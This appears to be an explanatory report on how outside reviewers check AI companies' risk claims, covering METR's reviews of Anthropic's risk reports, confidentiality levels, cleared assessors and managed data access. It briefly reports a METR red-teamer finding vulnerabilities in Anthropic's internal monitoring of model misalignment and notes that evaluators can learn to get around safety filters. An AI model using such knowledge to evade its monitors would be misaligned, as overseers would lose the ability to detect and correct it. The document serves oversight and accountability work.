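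On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had read the internal version of Anthropic's August report and nothing else. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on the company's safeguards, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. As advocates had suspected, the hidden evidence on this point was worse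 than the published evidence, but it did not overturn the main conclusion. Outsiders still don't know what the examples were, but they now know to trust the monitoring less, which they could not have learned from the redacted report.

春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic opened up further in mid-October, when it began giving six METR staff company computers, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. The article also reported that Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish.

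The reviewers had more access in November than in October, but the public had to take more of the results on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a competitive reason. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

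METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, reviewing an earlier report, METR (2026) had written that Anthropic's case did not adequately support its conclusion. METR agreed with that conclusion only because of other evidence, and would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's case alone. If METR had published only that it agreed, readers would have thought much better of Anthropic's argument than METR did.

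### Who reviews the reviewers

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has granted. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's published disagreements are evidence that it does not simply approve what it reads, but they are weaker evidence about what it would do if it could lose access over a harsh verdict.

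Companies can also influence which reviews the public hears about. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that gave companies a "silent exit option", which let them leave without an announcement. A company is most tempted to do so when the findings are bad, so a list of participants may make the industry look better than it is. METR also acknowledges in the report that its working relationships with the companies affected some of its judgement calls.

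Cotra's more basic objection, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), is that reviewers cannot yet verify claims about loss of control, because verification requires a precise claim and an accepted way of measuring it, and neither exists. Reviewers can offer only a judgement, which outsiders cannot inspect any more than they could inspect the company's. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can develop standards. For weapons, the public evidence could not include the methods themselves.

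The value of a review also depends on what the reviewers could examine and how much they may report. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. At the lowest level, evaluators can only send it questions and read the answers. At the middle level, they can see some of its internal workings. At the highest, they can see all of them and retrain the model, which helps to uncover abilities it does not show in ordinary use. Time also matters, and Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also helps if reviewers can question the developer. For a review of a report on sabotage in March 2026, METR (2026) got answers from Anthropic to more than two dozen questions.

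Every extra reader adds to the risk of a leak. An evaluator who can retrain a model or study its safety filters learns how to get around those filters. METR (2026) therefore sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out four options for reporting a review: publish nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary or a detailed report. A review may make a model safer even if nothing is published, because the company can fix what the reviewers find. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. But if nothing is published, outsiders have nothing to base a judgement on. Stating only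 that a review took place can mislead, since readers may take "experts reviewed this" to mean that the experts approved.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The company would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable, and the reviewers would say whether any cut affected their conclusions. Serious concerns that the company did not resolve would go to its board and, as a last resort, to a government body. November's assessment followed the rule about disclosing cuts, but the right to redact is hard to call narrow when a company uses it on most of the best evidence.

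### Reviewers with security clearances

Anthropic can choose to show METR its secrets, but the NSA can show its classified benchmark only to people with a clearance. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint assessors from federally funded research centres, which are nonprofits that work for the government under long-term contracts. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience working with the agencies involved.

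The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money and have no stake in whether a particular model passes the threshold. But they do depend on the government. The Defense Department would choose the assessors, and the NSA, which is part of the department, sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre on the list. The centres would be well placed to notice that a test left out an important skill, but would find it harder to say in public that their main customer had designed a bad test.

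The review would also take time and money, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. The federation compares this to the existing procedure for approving cloud services, in which an outside assessor examines the product and an agency then decides whether to authorise it. If the assessors' report were also classified, the benchmark would be better, but the public would have no new evidence about it. A short unclassified statement on whether the assessors found the test sound, and how many dissented, would give the public some evidence without revealing any test questions.

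### Putting the dangerous data in someone else's hands

In biology, researchers have tried an arrangement that lets other scientists examine the evidence itself. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch orders for dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025 by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, reported that this software missed many toxin variants designed with AI. The team told the software's makers and others responsible for biosecurity before telling the public, and helped develop patches. After the updates, the tools caught on average about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The team judged that likelihood by computer and did not make the toxins.

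The published paper contains the finding, the success of the patches and a general account of the work. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code and sorts them into tiers by how much harm they could do. Researchers requesting access give their identity, affiliation and intended use. If IBBIS approves the request after review, the researcher signs an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms and then receives the tier they need. The arrangement also provides for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

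This allows a stronger check than a reviewer's opinion, because a vetted scientist can repeat the analysis and look for mistakes. It also means that the people who made the claim don't choose who checks it. Anthropic picked the expert itself when it wanted an outside opinion on Amazon's report about Fable 5. By contrast, a critic of Microsoft can apply to IBBIS, and qualified critics could say so publicly if IBBIS turned them away.

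People with access to the data cannot confirm that a variant would be toxic, since nobody made one, or that the team deposited everything it had. The protection also depends on the vetting, because an approved user could copy the files. The 3% that still got through would remain useful to an attacker.

AI developers could deposit the records of their uplift trials in the same way. Independent biologists could then read the participants' plans and judge whether they would have worked. The public has had to take that part of Anthropic's 2025 result on trust.

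The methods differ in which of the five layers they let someone check:

| | Dangerous method | Test result | Threshold for concern | Criteria for a decision | Fact that a test took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Shows that the holder had it by a date, once opened | Shows that nobody altered the score | Shows that it came before the test | Shows that they came before the decision | Shows that a document exists, and cannot rule out others |
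| Zero-knowledge proof | Shows that it works, if a program can test it | Shows the score, if a program can grade it | Can show that a secret score passed a sealed threshold | Useful only for mechanical rules | Cannot rule out other tests |
| Outside reviewer | Can assess it, with the right expertise | Can confirm it, and sometimes repeat the test | Can compare it with the score | Can say whether the company followed them | Can look for unreported tests, if free to search |
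| Cleared assessor | Can examine classified methods | Can check how officials got it | Can say whether it is sensible | Can advise, while officials decide | Knows only of tests that officials reveal |
| Managed access to data | Lets vetted scientists study it | Lets vetted scientists recalculate it | Only if the holder deposits it | Only if the holder deposits them | Covers only the work that the holder deposits |
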